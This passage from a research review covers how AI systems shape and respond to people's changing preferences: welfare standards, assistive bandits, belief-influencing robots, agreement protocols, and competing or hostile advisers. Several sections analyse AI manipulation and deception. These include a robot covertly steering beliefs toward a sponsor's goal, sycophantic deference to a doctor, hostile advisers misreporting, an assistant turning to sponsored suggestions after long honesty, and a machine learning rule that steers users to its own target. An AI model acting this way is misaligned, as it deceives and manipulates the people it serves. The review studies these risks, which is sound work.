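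Unanimity can also permit policies that make a person feel worse. In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day, aims for two, and always drinks one unit less than his aim. The algorithm can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Every possible version of him, whether he aims for two, three or four, prefers drinking two units to drinking one, so the policy counts as unambiguously desirable. But the anxiety lowers his rating of his days from −1 to −5. The standard includes each version's preferences about water but leaves out what it is like for him to become that version.

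### What economists and philosophers would compute

Economists have often avoided these questions by assuming that tastes don't change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that differences in taste had explained no important behaviour. A modeller who follows them fits one reward function and attributes changes in behaviour to the person's circumstances and past experience. If that function depends on the person's current state, maximising it usually amounts to maximising real-time reward.

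Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that people can reverse their plans simply because of how they discount the future. Suppose someone counts anything later than today at half its value. Studying tomorrow takes effort worth 6 and brings a benefit of 10 the day after. Today the plan is worth (10 − 6)/2 = 2, but tomorrow it will be worth 5 − 6 = −1, and they will skip it. Strotz proposed that such people either bind themselves in advance or consider only plans they will actually carry out, and Robert Pollak later corrected his analysis. A modeller would work backwards from the last round, predicting the person's actual choice at each point. The two requests from the woman who ordered fast food look the same whether she merely discounts the future this way or has changed her mind about health. In the first case, her original request was a way of binding herself, which gives the assistant a good reason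 to honour it, but that reason is much weaker if she has changed her mind.

John Harsanyi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker accepted that tastes change and assumed that a person's ratings before and after the change are comparable. A modeller following their approach would put both sets of ratings on one scale before comparing outcomes. Jon Elster objected that this leaves open whose perspective should count, and warned of paternalism. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Douglas Bernheim and colleagues treat a person's outlook as partly that person's own choice. In their model, people evaluate the future with a mixture of their current and expected outlooks, so a modeller would have to estimate the weight on each.

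Parfit doubted that anyone can evaluate a life from outside time, since every evaluation happens at some moment. He discussed a present-aim theory, which says it is rational to act on one's current aims. A modeller would apply this by maximising initial reward and recalculating it whenever the person changes. Parfit also discussed a self-interest theory, which says people should do what is best for them in the long run. A modeller can't compute what is best until someone specifies what "best" means.

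Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. If energised Diana gets weight w and tired Diana gets 1 − w, three nudges are worth 600w − 300 and doing nothing is worth 30 − 330w, so nudging is better when w is above about 0.35. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but ask where the weights come from. If Diana resets them as she changes, her plans may become inconsistent. With w = 0.2 when tired and 0.8 when energised, she would reject the nudges beforehand and favour them afterwards. Her ratings may already include how much she cares about her future self, in which case the weights would count that concern twice.

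Philosophers have proposed simpler tests for single nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing the preferences the person uses to judge it, so he requires the person's approval both before and after. The "unambiguously desirable" standard extends his condition to whole policies.

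### Conflict within one person

People can also have conflicting preferences at a single moment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to eating crisps at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl might refill it, although the guest would rather have stopped eating.

In their model, a deliberate side decides whether to open an app and how much it wants to watch. An impulsive side can keep the person watching after that. Each item is worth v to the deliberate side while its interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item the deliberate side wants another with probability q. The impulsive side continues automatically with probability p, which measures how hard the content is to put down. The averages are

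items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate side wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive side adds p/(1 − p) more items, each wasting time worth W. If expected welfare is negative, the deliberate side doesn't open the app.

The table uses q = 0.9 and W = 1. In one case an item's value stays at 1.5, and in the other it is 1.5 + 0.4p, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable.

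| Pull on the impulsive side, p | Items watched | Welfare, fixed value | Welfare, value rises with pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (stays away) | 0 (stays away) |

If value is fixed, viewing peaks at 15 items when p is 5/6, the point where welfare reaches zero. With any stronger pull, the user quits. A platform that tracks only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. If value rises with pull, more engagement is good for the user up to p = 0.5 and bad beyond it.

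The platform in this model is meant to help its users, but it fails because the same data can result from a rise or a fall in welfare. A rise from 10 items to 11 could mean that the content holds the deliberate side's interest for longer, which raises welfare from 5 to 5.5, or that p has risen to 0.5, which lowers welfare to 4 if the value is fixed. Whether people open the app is better evidence, since the deliberate side makes that decision, but this relies on users predicting their own behaviour accurately. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election reported greater well-being. If leaving made them better off, users who predicted their welfare accurately would already have left.

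In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used a randomised experiment to estimate how much social media use is due to self-control problems. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. Letting people set limits on their own future use also reduced it substantially, which suggests that they had been using it more than they wanted. Using a model, the researchers attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

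The share of use due to the impulsive side doesn't translate directly into a loss of welfare. In the table, removing the impulsive side at p = 0.8 would cut viewing by 29%, from 14 items to 10. The four extra items reduce the user's welfare by 4 units whether an item is worth 1.5 or 1.82. That loss is 80% of what the user could have gained at 1.5, but only about half at 1.82.

Kleinberg and colleagues use a privileged standard, treating the preferences of a person's deliberate side as the person's real ones. Their model gives no weight to the impulsive side's enjoyment unless the deliberate side shares it. This is easy to accept when the choice is about eating crisps, but harder when someone's deliberate side is too harsh on them.

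### Governing how preferences form

*Constructive Alignment* argues that a system can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should govern how preferences form instead of choosing one set of preferences to satisfy. The system still maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but uses only policies that meet five constraints.

| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values stays below a limit, added up over time |
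| Reflective endorsement | The person's dissatisfaction with the whole course, looking back from x(H), stays below a limit |
| Bounded influence | The change in preferences relative to a baseline stays within limits, both in total and in each round |
| Epistemic integrity | The expected error in factual beliefs that shape preferences doesn't rise from one round to the next |
| Empowerment | The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

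Epistemic integrity can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which none of the eight standards could do because the two cases share the same numbers. Conspiracy theories make Bob's factual beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not affect Diana's. Reflective endorsement, however, relies on the person's judgement after the change, so Bob's case would pass, just as it does under final reward. Inner coherence might favour the assistant that soothes away its user's concern for her health, because she no longer feels any conflict when she orders fast food.

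Whether the constraint allows honest evidence also depends on how the designer measures error. Suppose a user gives a false claim a probability of 0.2 and sees an honest headline, which points to the truth with probability 0.6. If the user updates by Bayes' rule, their belief in the claim falls to 0.14 or rises to 0.27. Their expected squared error rises from 0.040 to 0.042, so the constraint forbids the headline. With a logarithmic measure, −ln(1 − x), expected error falls from 0.223 to 0.220, so the constraint allows it. *Constructive Alignment* suggests both squared and logarithmic measures for different kinds of belief. The logarithmic measure is safer for users who update correctly on honest evidence, because such evidence never increases their expected logarithmic error.

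The proposal does not specify the limits, the baseline or the measures of conflict. It includes the caveat that comparing people with how they would develop without intervention is inadequate when that development involves addiction or discrimination. Choosing a better baseline requires deciding which changes count as improvements, so the modeller still has to choose a welfare standard, but does so when setting the constraints. This makes the choice easier to inspect because the modeller has to write down each limit.

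In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) proposes judging systems by people's lasting capabilities to flourish rather than by their preferences, partly because an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. This standard avoids rewarding a system for the wants it creates, but someone still has to decide which capabilities matter and how much.

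### Telling change from noise

All these standards assume that the modeller can tell when preferences have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable people's moral judgements are when they answer the same question repeatedly. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

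On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Keswani and colleagues argue that this link with difficulty shows the changes are more than random noise. It is weak evidence, because a person with fixed preferences who sometimes errs would also waver most when the two patients seem almost equally deserving. Better evidence comes from the models they fitted to each person's answers in each session, which agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was small (−0.12), but noise that stays the same over time would not produce it.

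Comparing answers within and between sessions gives a sharper test. Suppose someone picks patient A with probability 0.9 each time a certain comparison appears. Two of their answers will differ 18% of the time, whether they gave them on the same day or a week apart. If the probability of picking A drops to 0.1 between sessions, answers from the same session still differ 18% of the time, but answers from before and after the change differ 82% of the time.

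Even a perfect test for changes in preferences wouldn't show whether an algorithm should follow the new ones. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An algorithm should follow their earlier answers in the first case and their later ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle which to follow and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

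The instability also made people harder to predict. Models trained on each person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the most stable group. In three of four tests on the unstable group, a model trained on one session became less accurate over later sessions. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices over a short period, so doctors might be more consistent, and changes over years could be much larger.

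Noise is especially troublesome for standards that use several versions of a person's preferences. A modeller who fits a separate reward function to each session could mistake a few careless answers for a new set of preferences. Those answers alone could then rule out a policy under the unambiguously desirable standard. If they came in the last session, they would determine the evaluation of the whole interaction under final reward. Before relying this heavily on any fitted preference, a modeller should check that it predicts the person's answers in a session that wasn't used to fit it.

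## Designing an algorithm that helps a person who is still learning

An algorithm designed only to improve a person's welfare can still serve them badly. The person may not yet know what they like or how a task works, which makes their choices poor evidence of what would help them. The algorithm then also needs to improve what they know, though whether a particular change counts as help depends on the welfare standard. Models of such help differ mainly in their assumptions about how the person learns or responds.

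### A person who is still finding out what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person and a robot who share a bandit problem. In each round, the person asks for an option, y. The robot sees the request and picks an option, a, which may differ from y. The person then finds out how good a was, but the robot does not. The person's tastes stay fixed in this model, and the state x is what the person has learned about each option.

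Suppose a music assistant plays either folk or jazz each evening. The listener enjoys folk on 50% of evenings and knows this from long experience. They would enjoy jazz on 80% of evenings but have never heard it. They ask for jazz first, and after that for whichever they have enjoyed on a larger share of evenings so far. There is a 20% chance that they don't enjoy the first jazz evening. Jazz's share is then 0, so they ask only for folk from then on.

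Much work on learning preferences assumes that people know what they want and make only random mistakes. Under that assumption, the assistant can play whatever the person has asked for most often, and Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however long the interaction lasts. This policy fails with the disappointed listener. If ties go to the latest request, the assistant plays folk from the second evening onwards and counts every further request as evidence for folk. Over 1,000 evenings, the listener misses about 300 enjoyable ones.

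An assistant that models learning would infer that all these requests stem from a single bad evening. It could play jazz ten more times despite the requests. The listener's average for jazz would then have a 97% chance of being above one half, in which case they would start asking for it. If they instead enjoyed jazz only 30% of the time, the trial would give them two fewer enjoyable evenings on average than granting the requests.

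Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person asks most often for the option with the best average so far, the robot can bring the average loss per round down to zero by retrying every option at ever longer intervals and otherwise following the most frequent request.

### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

Now suppose the listener follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. After a good evening they ask for the same music again, and after a bad one the other kind. Without the algorithm's help, they leave jazz after 20% of jazz evenings and folk after 50% of folk evenings, so they spend 0.5/(0.2 + 0.5) = 71% of their evenings on jazz. They enjoy about 86 fewer evenings in 1,000 than if they always chose jazz, and this shortfall doesn't shrink with experience.

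However, the assistant can tell from this listener's requests exactly how the previous evening went. If it played jazz and they ask for jazz again, they enjoyed it. The assistant therefore has the same data as a learner who observes the rewards directly. It could play each kind of music 30 times and then stay with the better one. This would lose about 11 enjoyable evenings in 1,000, nine from playing folk during the trial and about two from the small risk of picking the wrong music. Chan and colleagues prove that when each reward is either good or bad, a robot helping such a person can do as well as the best possible bandit algorithm.

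The amount of information in the requests limits how accurately the robot can choose. To pick wrongly at most a fraction f of the time among N options, the robot needs requests that carry at least (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. For 16 options and a 10% error rate, that is 2.6 bits. If the requests carry less, no algorithm can keep the robot's error rate that low.

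Chan and colleagues also trained robots to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward compared with no help.

| How the person chooses | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person knows their preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
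| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours uncertain options) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (nearly optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The wrong assumption made the robot worse than no robot in four of the five cases. (The small loss with the correct model in the last row comes from imperfect training.) Allowing for the wrong kind of learning can also do harm. A robot trained for Thompson sampling left the person in the first row 2.18 worse off. But a robot trained for that person helped all four imperfect learners, so it might be a reasonable default when the modeller doesn't know how someone learns.

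These results depend on the robot knowing how the person turns experience into requests, and the experiments used no real people. The result for win-stay, lose-shift is especially fragile, because if a listener who enjoyed the jazz asks for folk just for a change, the robot wrongly infers that they disliked the jazz.

### Planning to correct the person's picture of a task

The assistive robot mostly gathers information, whereas Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, let a robot plan how to change what the person believes. They include the person's beliefs about the task in the state of a Markov decision process, and train a neural network on records of people learning the task to model how those beliefs change. The robot then chooses actions partly for their effect on the person's later beliefs.

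A small example shows why such a robot concentrates its effort early. Suppose the person's understanding of the task starts with an error of 1, and each round adds a penalty equal to the current error. Practice alone removes 10% of the error per round. If the robot gives a demonstration, it incurs a penalty of 1, but the round removes half the error instead of 10%.

| Demonstrations at the start | Cost of demonstrating | Cost of errors | Total |
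|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

A demonstration reduces the loss in later rounds by a total of four times the current error, so it is worthwhile only while the error is above 0.25. A robot that assumes the person's beliefs won't change expects no reduction and never demonstrates. The number of remaining rounds also matters, because the first demonstration takes four rounds to make up for the loss it adds.

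Tian and colleagues found this pattern in simulations where a person and a robot jointly steered a robot arm. In one, the person wanted to put an object on one of three trays and hadn't noticed that only one tray had room. A robot that modelled the person's learning pushed harder at first. The person then needed less help, and the task went better. A robot that ignored learning pushed too weakly to change the person's mind and eventually carried out their commands.

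The researchers then tested the method on ten people who steered a real robot arm with hand gestures. The arm's movements were biased in one direction, and the teaching robot exaggerated this bias at first so that people would notice it sooner. Participants' commands were significantly closer to optimal with the teaching robot than when they practised alone (p = 0.001). This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each attempt lasted about a minute, and performance was measured while the robot was still teaching, so the test doesn't show how well people would steer without the robot's teaching a week later.

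The planner changes the person's beliefs whenever doing so raises the robot's reward, and in the tray simulation the designers assumed that the robot knew the right tray. If a sponsor paid for another tray, the planner would make the same early effort to get the person to want that one. The person might not notice this influence. Participants in the experiment did not report learning more or understanding the arm better with the teaching robot, even though their steering had improved.

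The method infers beliefs from behaviour by assuming that people act almost optimally given what they currently believe. If someone steers badly because they don't plan far enough ahead, the fitted model will represent this as a false belief about the arm. The robot may then try to correct a belief that was accurate.

### Agreement by conversation

In many tasks, the person and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. A doctor can examine a patient, for example, while a predictive model has data on thousands of other patients. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who reason by Bayes' rule from the same prior can't disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. Scott Aaronson later showed that a limited number of messages is enough for approximate agreement. But no doctor can apply Bayes' rule to everything they have observed.

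*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian reasoning with calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. The paper also requires forecasts to be calibrated given what the other side has just said. On days when the doctor says 70% in reply to the model's 40%, 70% of the patients should turn out to have the disease. People who apply Bayes' rule to a correct prior meet this condition, but others can meet it too, and the paper gives an efficient method to make any predictive model meet it.

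Each day brings a new patient. The model and the doctor take turns to recommend a treatment until each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than their own, on a scale of utility from 0 to 1. If both are calibrated, then over a long enough series of days they agree within

1/(εδ)

rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. With ε and δ both at 0.1, this is at most 100 rounds on 90% of days.

The bound holds because utility is limited to a scale from 0 to 1. In outline, when a calibrated party replaces a recommendation because they expect to gain more than ε, they do gain that much on average. If ε is 0.1 and more than 10% of days had 100 rounds of such disagreement, the average gain per day would be more than 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 = 1, which is impossible on that scale.

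If the two sides exchange probabilities instead of recommendations, the bound is 1/(ε²δ), because the proof tracks squared error.

| Tolerance ε (δ = 0.1) | Rounds, exchanging recommendations | Rounds, exchanging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 4,000 |

With probabilities for several diagnoses, the values in the last column are multiplied by the number of diagnoses, while the middle column stays the same. Recommendations are also easier for a doctor to give than probabilities. Still, no doctor will go through 100 rounds for one patient, so the result is useful in practice only if most conversations end much sooner than the bound allows.

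Agreement makes the final answer at least as good on average as either side's first answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the two have pooled their information. Suppose two coins are tossed, the doctor sees one and the model sees the other, and both have to predict whether the coins match. Both predict 50%, which is calibrated, so they agree immediately, even though together they had enough information to be certain.

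A calibrated model can still defer too early to the person it advises. If a doctor's forecasts are calibrated, a model that repeats the doctor's latest forecast is also calibrated, but the conversation then ends and any other information the model had goes unused. An audit of calibration would therefore miss this deference, which matters for chatbots that tend to agree with their users.

The doctor's task is easier than full Bayesian reasoning but still hard. The doctor has to adjust to the model's statements by the right amount, neither ignoring them nor deferring to them completely. Doctors are unlikely to manage this without regular feedback on how their patients fared.

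### Several self-interested advisers

Agreement protocols assume that both sides report honestly. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study companies whose models advise a user and that want to influence the user's decision for their own ends. Each company commits to how its model will converse, as it does when it releases a model with fixed weights. The user knows these commitments, talks to the models and then acts.

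Competition helps if some weighted mix of the advisers' utilities comes close to the user's own. Formally, there must be weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(action, outcome) + c − u(action, outcome)| ≤ ε

for every action and outcome, where u is the user's utility and Uᵢ is adviser i's. It isn't enough for u to be some combination of the Uᵢ, because negative weights don't count. A single adviser who wants the exact opposite of what the user wants is no help.

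Suppose two drug companies advise a doctor, who must prescribe one of their two drugs. Each company's utility is the patient's benefit, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes that company's drug. The average of the companies' utilities is then the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor picks. Adding the constant c = −0.1 to this average gives exactly the patient's benefit, although both companies are biased.

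In equilibrium, the doctor then does as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser. Either company could switch to giving the advice that such an adviser would give, but at a Nash equilibrium neither gains by switching, so the average of their utilities can't rise either. That average is the doctor's utility plus a constant, so the doctor wouldn't gain from a perfectly aligned adviser. When the match is only approximate, the doctor loses at most 2ε.

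This argument works only if the result is the same whichever company switches. This condition holds if a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the doctor to the best action. It also holds if the doctor evaluates all the models first and then uses only the best one, which is perhaps closer to how hospitals buy software.

The condition fails when the advisers share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. Both companies would rather the doctor prescribe either drug than nothing, so weighting them equally overstates the value of drugs by 0.1 relative to no treatment. Even with the best constant correction, drugs are overvalued by 0.05 and no treatment is undervalued by 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1. A third drug company wouldn't remove the shared bias, but an insurer that prefers fewer prescriptions might.

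Competition can also fail when the advisers ignore each other. In an example from the paper, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge's utility is 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor gains only from convictions and a defence lawyer only from acquittals, and their utilities add up to the judge's. Suppose each advises as if the judge heard nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict by default. The defence lawyer makes half of the guilty look innocent. The judge then averages 5/3 instead of 2, no better than convicting everyone. A prosecutor who took the defence into account would gain by exposing the guilty.

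Collina and colleagues tested whether a good mix is likely to exist. They gave a language model 100 variants of a prompt and compared its answers with a target. The best weighted mix of variants had about 52% less squared error than the best single variant on ethical judgements, and at least 71% less on film ratings. This supports the idea that a mix can be much better aligned than any of its parts. However, the theorem needs a small error for every action and outcome, which a low average error doesn't guarantee.

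Cancelling random errors can also take many models. If every adviser's utility equals the user's plus independent noise, and there are ten actions and ten outcomes, the paper's formula guarantees ε = 0.05 with 95% probability for about 1,660 advisers. Fewer might be enough, especially with well-chosen weights. But models trained on similar data probably share many errors, and adding more such models would not cancel the shared errors.

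The user also has to interpret every adviser correctly, or at least identify the best one, and their utility has to stay fixed. The model therefore doesn't cover an adviser that could change what the user wants. If the drug company could do this, it might do better by persuading patients to value medication than by competing to inform their doctor.

### How much to tell one adviser that may be hostile

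A user with only one adviser can't rely on competition to keep it honest. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much such a user should reveal when they can't tell whether the adviser shares their goals or wants the opposite.

The user gains 1 for treating a patient who needs treatment, loses 1 for treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 for not treating. They know what share of patients need treatment, but not which ones. They can give the adviser a further attribute of each patient, and the adviser reports how need depends on that attribute. The adviser can misreport this, but the user will detect a report that doesn't match the overall share.

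Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the attribute singles out 10% of patients. At best, all of these need treatment, and the user gains 0.1 per patient in the population. At worst, none do, but a hostile adviser says they all do, and the user loses 0.1. The adviser can't get the other 90% treated, because the user treats a group only if at least half of it seems to need treatment. If half of the other 90% needed treatment, the overall share would be at least 45%, not 30%. The user can therefore limit the possible loss by restricting how many patients the attribute singles out.

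If 40% need treatment, a hostile adviser has more room to lie. An attribute that splits patients 40 to 60 could identify exactly those who need treatment, for a gain of 0.4. But the adviser could claim that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known share, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. A user who believes the claim treats the 60% who don't need it and loses 0.6. Using an attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients prevents this reversal and limits both the gain and the loss to about 0.2.

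The best choice depends on how likely the adviser is to be hostile. The table shows the expected payoff per patient when 40% need treatment.

| Probability that the adviser is hostile | Single out 40% | Single out just under 20% | Reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |

The user should single out 40% if the probability is below one third, just under 20% if it is between one third and one half, and nobody if it is higher. These figures assume the best case with a friendly adviser and the worst case with a hostile one. A real attribute will usually be less informative, which reduces both the possible gain and the possible harm.

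Competing advisers protect a user even if each adviser is biased, as long as the advisers' interests together cover the user's. The user in Fudenberg and Liang's model is protected without this condition, but has to give up some good advice. This user knows the overall share of patients who need treatment and rejects any report that contradicts it. A user who let the adviser revise that figure would lose the protection.

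The model also covers only a single decision. Over many decisions, the user could compare the adviser's reports with what happened to the patients. But a hostile adviser could give good advice until the user trusted it with more patients, like the shopping assistant that was honest for 500 days and then switched to sponsored suggestions. Fudenberg and Liang leave open the cases of repeated interaction and of advisers that are only partly aligned.

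## Fitting a model to people and testing it

An assistive robot with the wrong model of how a person learns can leave that person worse off than having no robot at all, so modellers need to know whether their models describe real people. A good fit to past data isn't enough, because very different models can produce the same data.

### One data set, three explanations

Suppose a platform shows a viewer 20 chess videos a week for three weeks. The viewer clicks on 4 of them in the first week, 8 in the second and 12 in the third. The platform's log records only the topic of each video. At least three explanations fit:

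- The viewer's taste moved. Exposure raised their chance of clicking on any chess video from 20% to 40% and then 60%.
- The algorithm found a fixed taste. The viewer has always clicked on 80% of videos of games and never on lessons. Games made up 25% of the chess videos in the first week, 50% in the second and 75% in the third.
- The viewer is steering. They like 20% of chess videos throughout, but they have noticed that clicking on chess pushes politics out of their feed. They therefore click on 4 extra videos in the second week and 8 in the third.

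An intervention in the fourth week could resolve the question, but more weeks of the same log wouldn't. The table gives the expected clicks on 20 chess videos if a quarter of the platform's chess videos show games.

| Intervention | Taste moved | Fixed taste found | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chess videos, unannounced | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Random chess videos, after telling the viewer that clicks won't affect their feed | 12 | 4 | 4 |
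| A two-month pause, then the third week's recommender | 12 or fewer | 12 | 12 |

The two random weeks together separate all three explanations. One viewer is enough, because a click rate of 20% produces 8 or more clicks out of 20 only 3% of the time, and a rate of 60% produces fewer than 8 only 2% of the time. Smaller changes take far more data to detect. The platform would have to show about 750 videos to tell a rate of 25% from one of 20% with a 5% chance of each kind of error.

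A pause is less informative. If clicks fall afterwards, the viewer's taste probably changed and the change then faded, but if they don't fall, all three explanations remain possible. Pausing the use of an assistant also takes away a useful tool. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that worse performance without the tool doesn't show that using it damaged the person's abilities. That person's performance should be compared with that of people who have a different history of use and do the same task, also without the tool.

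The platform could also ask the viewer what they think their clicks do. If the viewer says that their clicks push politics out of the feed, that would be evidence of steering, but someone can know how a feed works without acting on it. These questions are most useful alongside an experiment that changes what people believe about the algorithm, as Cen and colleagues' music player experiment did.

### Testing whether tastes are fixed

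Leqi and colleagues' comics experiment ruled out one of these explanations by having two groups read the same 50 comics in orders set in advance, so no algorithm could be learning what they liked. One group of 40 people rotated through the five series, while the other, of 38, read ten comics from one series before starting the next. Average ratings were significantly higher in the rotating group for three of the five series.

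Those averages combined opposite reactions. People who read comics every day rated all five series higher in blocks, by 0.4 to 0.7 points on the nine-point scale, while everyone else rated all five higher in rotation, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. A single update rule fitted to everyone would therefore predict that variety helps, which was wrong for the daily readers.

In the block order, readers reach the last series after 40 other comics, so general tiredness could lower its ratings even if they like it as much as before. Leqi and colleagues list boredom as an uncontrolled factor and suggest adding a random order for comparison. The subgroups were also small (33 daily readers and 45 others). The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats one person's ratings as if they came from unrelated people.

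Ratings may also miss part of what people want. Readers who chose their own comics gave slightly lower total ratings than those who got recommendations from one of the bandit algorithms (319 against 324). Yet 81% of them said afterwards that the comics had captured their preferences well, compared with 75% of the other group. Both differences are small and exploratory, but a modeller who fits only the ratings would miss the second one.

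### People and machines that adapt to each other

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, let both sides adapt, whereas only the reader could change when the order of the comics was fixed in advance. A participant moved a cursor to choose a number h while a machine chose a number m. The height of a bar showed the participant's current cost, which they had to keep as low as possible. They couldn't see m, and the experimenters sometimes reversed the controls so that participants couldn't memorise a good position.

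The machine's cost was m²/2 + h² − hm. The participant's cost had a similar formula but reached its minimum at a different point, so the two sides' interests were neither the same nor opposed. The researchers ran three experiments with 20 people each, keeping the costs the same but changing the machine's learning method.

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted m during each 40-second trial to reduce its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed m stayed fixed, and theory predicts a Nash equilibrium. At the fastest speed the machine copied h almost immediately. A participant who gets used to this is in effect choosing both numbers, which makes them the leader in a Stackelberg game.

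In the second experiment, the machine repeatedly estimated how the participant reacted to changes in m and chose its best policy given that estimate. If both sides keep adapting, they should approach a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each correctly anticipates how the other reacts.

In the third experiment, the machine set m = Lh and tried two slightly different values of L in successive trials. It then moved L in the direction that had lowered its own cost. In theory, it should reach h = m = 0, where its cost is lowest.

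| Machine's method | Predicted h and m | Participant's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't adjust | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Adjusts m very fast | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Estimates the participant's reactions | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its policy L | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

People's behaviour mostly matched the predictions. In the first experiment, their choices were close to the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed and to the Stackelberg outcome at the fastest, and differed significantly from the other prediction in each case. In the second, the policies moved significantly towards the predicted equilibrium, but the numbers people chose did not change significantly. In the third, the machine's final cost did not differ significantly from its minimum, although its final L differed significantly from the predicted value. With only 20 people, finding no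 significant difference is fairly weak evidence of a match, so the significant shifts between outcomes are more convincing.

The third method works because L determines which combinations of h and m the participant can reach. Their best choice is h = 0.2 when L = 1, about 0.09 when L = 0.7, and 0 when L = 5/11. The participant responds optimally every time and still ends up at the machine's target. If the machine had committed to a single value of m, the lowest cost it could have reached was 0.016. The machine also never had to learn the participant's cost function.

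A modeller therefore needs to know the algorithm's learning rule and how fast it learns, as well as both sides' payoffs, to predict the outcome. An operator can change the rule and the speed without changing the stated objective. Evidence that users respond sensibly doesn't rule out that someone is steering them. However, more sophisticated learning doesn't always help the machine. Its predicted cost was twice as high in the second experiment as in the first, because it treated the participant's way of reacting as fixed when the machine's own policy was changing how the participant reacted.

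The task leaves out much of what makes real interaction hard to model. The experimenters gave participants a fixed goal. Participants made one kind of choice, immediately saw its cost on a bar, and couldn't switch to another machine. No platform shows its users a bar measuring how well it serves them. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how displaying costs affects behaviour in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, which helps show how much the results depend on the bar. The experiments are good evidence that people adapt to a machine's policy, but they don't test any rule for how tastes or beliefs change.

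### Beliefs that don't move, or reports that don't

The sycophancy experiments measured people's views before and after a single conversation. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that asked about beliefs after every round. The 240 participants did ten rounds each of grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each round they saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

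The benchmark was Bayes' rule. If someone's initial belief p counts for as much as S observations, then after c correct answers and f wrong ones their belief should be

(Sp + c) / (S + c + f)

With p = 0.7 and S = 10, for example, one wrong answer should lower the belief to 7/11, or 64%.

On average, people's reports moved about half as far as this rule implies (a slope of 0.49). However, 67% of the reports didn't change at all, and among those that did, the slope was 0.95. A model with two parts fits this pattern better than one in which a person makes half of the correct adjustment every time. The two parts are a probability that the report changes and a rule for how far it moves when it does. Reports were more likely to change when the result was further from what the person had expected.

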